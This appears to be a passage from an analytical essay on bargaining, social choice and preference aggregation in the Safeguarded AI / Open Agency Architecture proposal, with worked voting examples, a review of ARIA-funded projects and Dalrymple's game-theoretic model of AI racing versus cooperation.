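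That might seem an improvement, since Nash's rule otherwise penalises cautious parties. *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* (Sobel, 1981) also found a fairly reassuring result for two parties dividing several goods. Under a class of rules that includes Nash's and Kalai and Smorodinsky's, the parties' lies about their utilities can lead to the division that a competitive market would produce if both had equal incomes.

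The OAA has a further problem because it would use the same reports to search for plans. If Household tries to bargain better by pretending not to mind risk, the planner may find a plan that gives Household a high average gain but a real chance of ruin.

Reviewers can check Port's claims against its accounts, but they have no comparable way to check how much Household loves its home. AI advisers would make the problem worse by working out which lie would benefit each client most. The safety certificate wouldn't reveal these lies, because it covers what a plan does in the world-model, not how much the parties value the result.

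### What researchers have tested

ARIA's call partly addressed these problems. It funded projects of up to 18 months with £3.4 million, less than 6 per cent of the programme's budget. One of its topics was "quantitative bargaining solutions" for irreconcilable differences in goals, preferences and attitudes to risk. ARIA planned to judge the projects by how much they shaped the design and use of Safeguarded AI, whether through mathematics, software, legally workable procedures or philosophical insights.

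ARIA funded six projects. Markus Brill's project at the University of Warwick is about combining people's safety preferences, and Aviv Ovadya's at the AI & Democracy Foundation is about using deliberation to write specifications for AI. The Meaning Alignment Institute is working on better formal models of society. The other three concern AI that follows the law, the governance of AI research organisations, and ways to verify safety without revealing private information, and none of the six has "bargaining" in its title.

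The Warwick project has supported at least one paper, *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026). The paper treats collective consent as a problem of social choice, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into decisions. This is relevant to waivers by groups, but dividing the gains among parties who could walk away is a different problem.

Experiments on AI-assisted deliberation have also mostly concerned agreement. The best known used the Habermas Machine, a system based on a language model that Google DeepMind researchers described in 2024. It read participants' private opinions on a political question, drafted statements for the group, and revised them in response to criticism. Participants tended to prefer its statements to those of human mediators. Work on generative social choice uses language models to write statements that represent the range of opinion in a population.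 In collective constitutional AI, members of the public help choose the principles that developers use to train a model.

These methods could help Port, Farms and Household write down shared principles, and perhaps a specification. But someone can endorse a statement such as "flood defences should be fair to everyone" without giving anything up. To test a bargain, researchers would need participants who have something to lose and could gain by lying, and a known outcome if the talks fail.

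Ordinary AI training already combines the preferences of many people, though usually implicitly. Developers ask evaluators which of two responses is better and train a reward model to predict the answers. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that, under idealised conditions, the standard method ranks responses by their Borda scores, where a response's score is the probability that a random evaluator prefers it to a random alternative. The method therefore favours responses that many people find acceptable over ones that some love and others hate.

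Borda scores are a poor guide when a planner can generate many similar options. Port prefers Wall and Farms prefers Reservoir, so the plans tie if they are the only two. If the planner adds a slightly worse copy of Wall, and each voter gives two points to its favourite and one to its second choice, Wall gets two points from Port and one from Farms, while Reservoir gets only two from Farms. Adding the copy makes Wall win, even though neither voter would choose the copy. It would not change the result under Nash's bargaining rule.

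"Nash learning from human feedback", one of the newer methods that Halpern and colleagues survey, works directly with people's comparisons between responses without first reducing them to a single score. Despite the name, it is not Nash bargaining, and it has no disagreement point to protect parties who would be better off without a deal.

*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) compares AI systems to voting rules and observes that they often ignore stakeholders completely or give them no way to contribute. It suggests that this is arguably more extreme than dictatorship, where at least one voter's preferences count.

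### Should an AI combine preferences at all?

Conitzer and colleagues think social choice theory should guide AI developers. They expect a principled method to be fairer, to produce more accurate judgements because people from different backgrounds notice different things, and to win wider support. They also warn that developers who improvise may repeat mistakes that voting theorists understood long ago. In one of their examples, 23 voters rank three options:

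| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Three reasonable voting rules elect three different winners from the same votes. Under the Borda rule, C wins with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant-runoff voting first eliminates C, which has the fewest first choices, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. Ranked pairs compares the options two at a time. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so the method drops the narrowest of these results, A over B, and B wins.

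The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in the 1950s that no voting rule can avoid every problem of this kind. Any rule that produces a consistent ranking from any set of votes, respects unanimous preferences, and compares two options without considering how people rank any others must make one voter a dictator. Nash's rule doesn't meet the third condition, because its comparison of Wall and Reservoir depends on a third outcome, the disagreement point.

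Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that aggregate preferences are the right goal. What people tell a developer may be a poor guide to what is good for them or for others. For example, most users might say they would enjoy a model that can reproduce copyrighted stories, but this doesn't settle whether the model should do so. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would consider giving the copyright holders a veto. They also think that building an AI to serve everyone's preferences impartially is politically infeasible, because every developer with a realistic chance of building one has incentives to do something else. Trying to build it could also concentrate enormous power in its creators.

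Their alternative is for people to negotiate standards for each role that AI systems play. A self-driving car would follow the rules of the road, and an assistant would serve its user without harming others. People who disagree about what is good can often agree on such standards. When an AI system hardly affects outsiders, people who can't agree on standards for it can each run their own system.

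Much of this criticism applies to adding up everyone's utilities, which the OAA does not have to do. Nash's rule does not require comparing Port's units with Farms', and it leaves no party worse off than it would be without a deal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are sympathetic to bargaining. But their doubts about whether people have complete and stable preferences apply equally to Nash's rule, which needs a number from every party for every plan.

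Their advice suggests a more modest version of the OAA, in which stakeholders negotiate the prohibitions and then pursue their own plans within them. This would suit Port's decisions about its docks. The parties would still need to bargain over shared decisions, such as where to build a flood defence or how to use the one AI system that is supposed to end the acute risk period.

### Would rivals join?

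Dalrymple saw a practical reason for rivals to work together, besides their shared fear of a catastrophe. In the annex to Kolly and Segerie's explainer, he writes that different AI companies are good at different parts of the architecture, so he thought it would suit a joint project like the International Space Station better than a single secretive one like the Manhattan Project. His roadmap called for a formal commitment from the leading companies by 2028 and an international consortium by 2029. Kolly and Segerie warned that major companies would have to agree to stop building larger models for at least a year. By May 2026, Ammann thought timely international consensus was less likely.

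Dalrymple's original thesis includes a simple game that shows when cooperation would pay. Each of two players either commits to using very capable AI only with quantitative safety guarantees, or races ahead with mainstream methods. An accident is worth 0 to both, and winning the race without an accident is worth 1. Safe methods take T years to end the acute risk period, and until then they earn only a fraction α₀ of what unrestricted AI would earn. The share of the total value that they preserve is

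α = α₀ × (1 − γᵀ) + γᵀ,

where γ = 1/1.0533, because the model discounts each year's returns by the US interest rate at the time, 5.33 per cent. If safe methods take 10 years and earn 16.9 per cent in the meantime, α is about 0.66. Dalrymple thought people at the time expected something more like 30 years and 3 per cent, which gives only 0.23.

To keep the example simple, assume that safe methods never cause accidents, that a player who races always beats one who holds back, and that two racers have equal chances. Assume too that losing to a rival whose AI works properly preserves half the value. With α at 0.66, a player can expect:

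| What the players do | If racing has a 20% chance of an accident | If racing has a 50% chance of an accident |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| This player races alone | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Both race | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| Only the rival races | 0.40 | 0.25 |

At 20 per cent, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Both players would be better off if both held back, but each does better by racing, whatever the other does. At 50 per cent, neither has a reason to race if the other holds back. This is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag together but will settle for hares if they don't trust each other. If α is only 0.23, both players would rather race than hold back together, even at 50 per cent. Dalrymple hoped that his programme would make cooperation more attractive by showing that safe methods could arrive sooner and earn more along the way.

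Trust still matters in the stag hunt, because a player who expects the other to race should race too. With these numbers, holding back makes sense only if the rival is at least 44 per cent likely to do the same. That sounds achievable with two players, but with ten, even if each of the other nine independently has a 90 per cent chance of holding back, the chance that all nine do is only 39 per cent.

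The game also assumes that the bargain has already succeeded. Dalrymple expected a safe system to serve many parties, so in his model the player that doesn't build it still gets at least 99 per cent as much as the one that does. If the weaker player expected only half as much, it would get 0.33 by holding back and 0.50 by racing alone, so it would have no reason to join.
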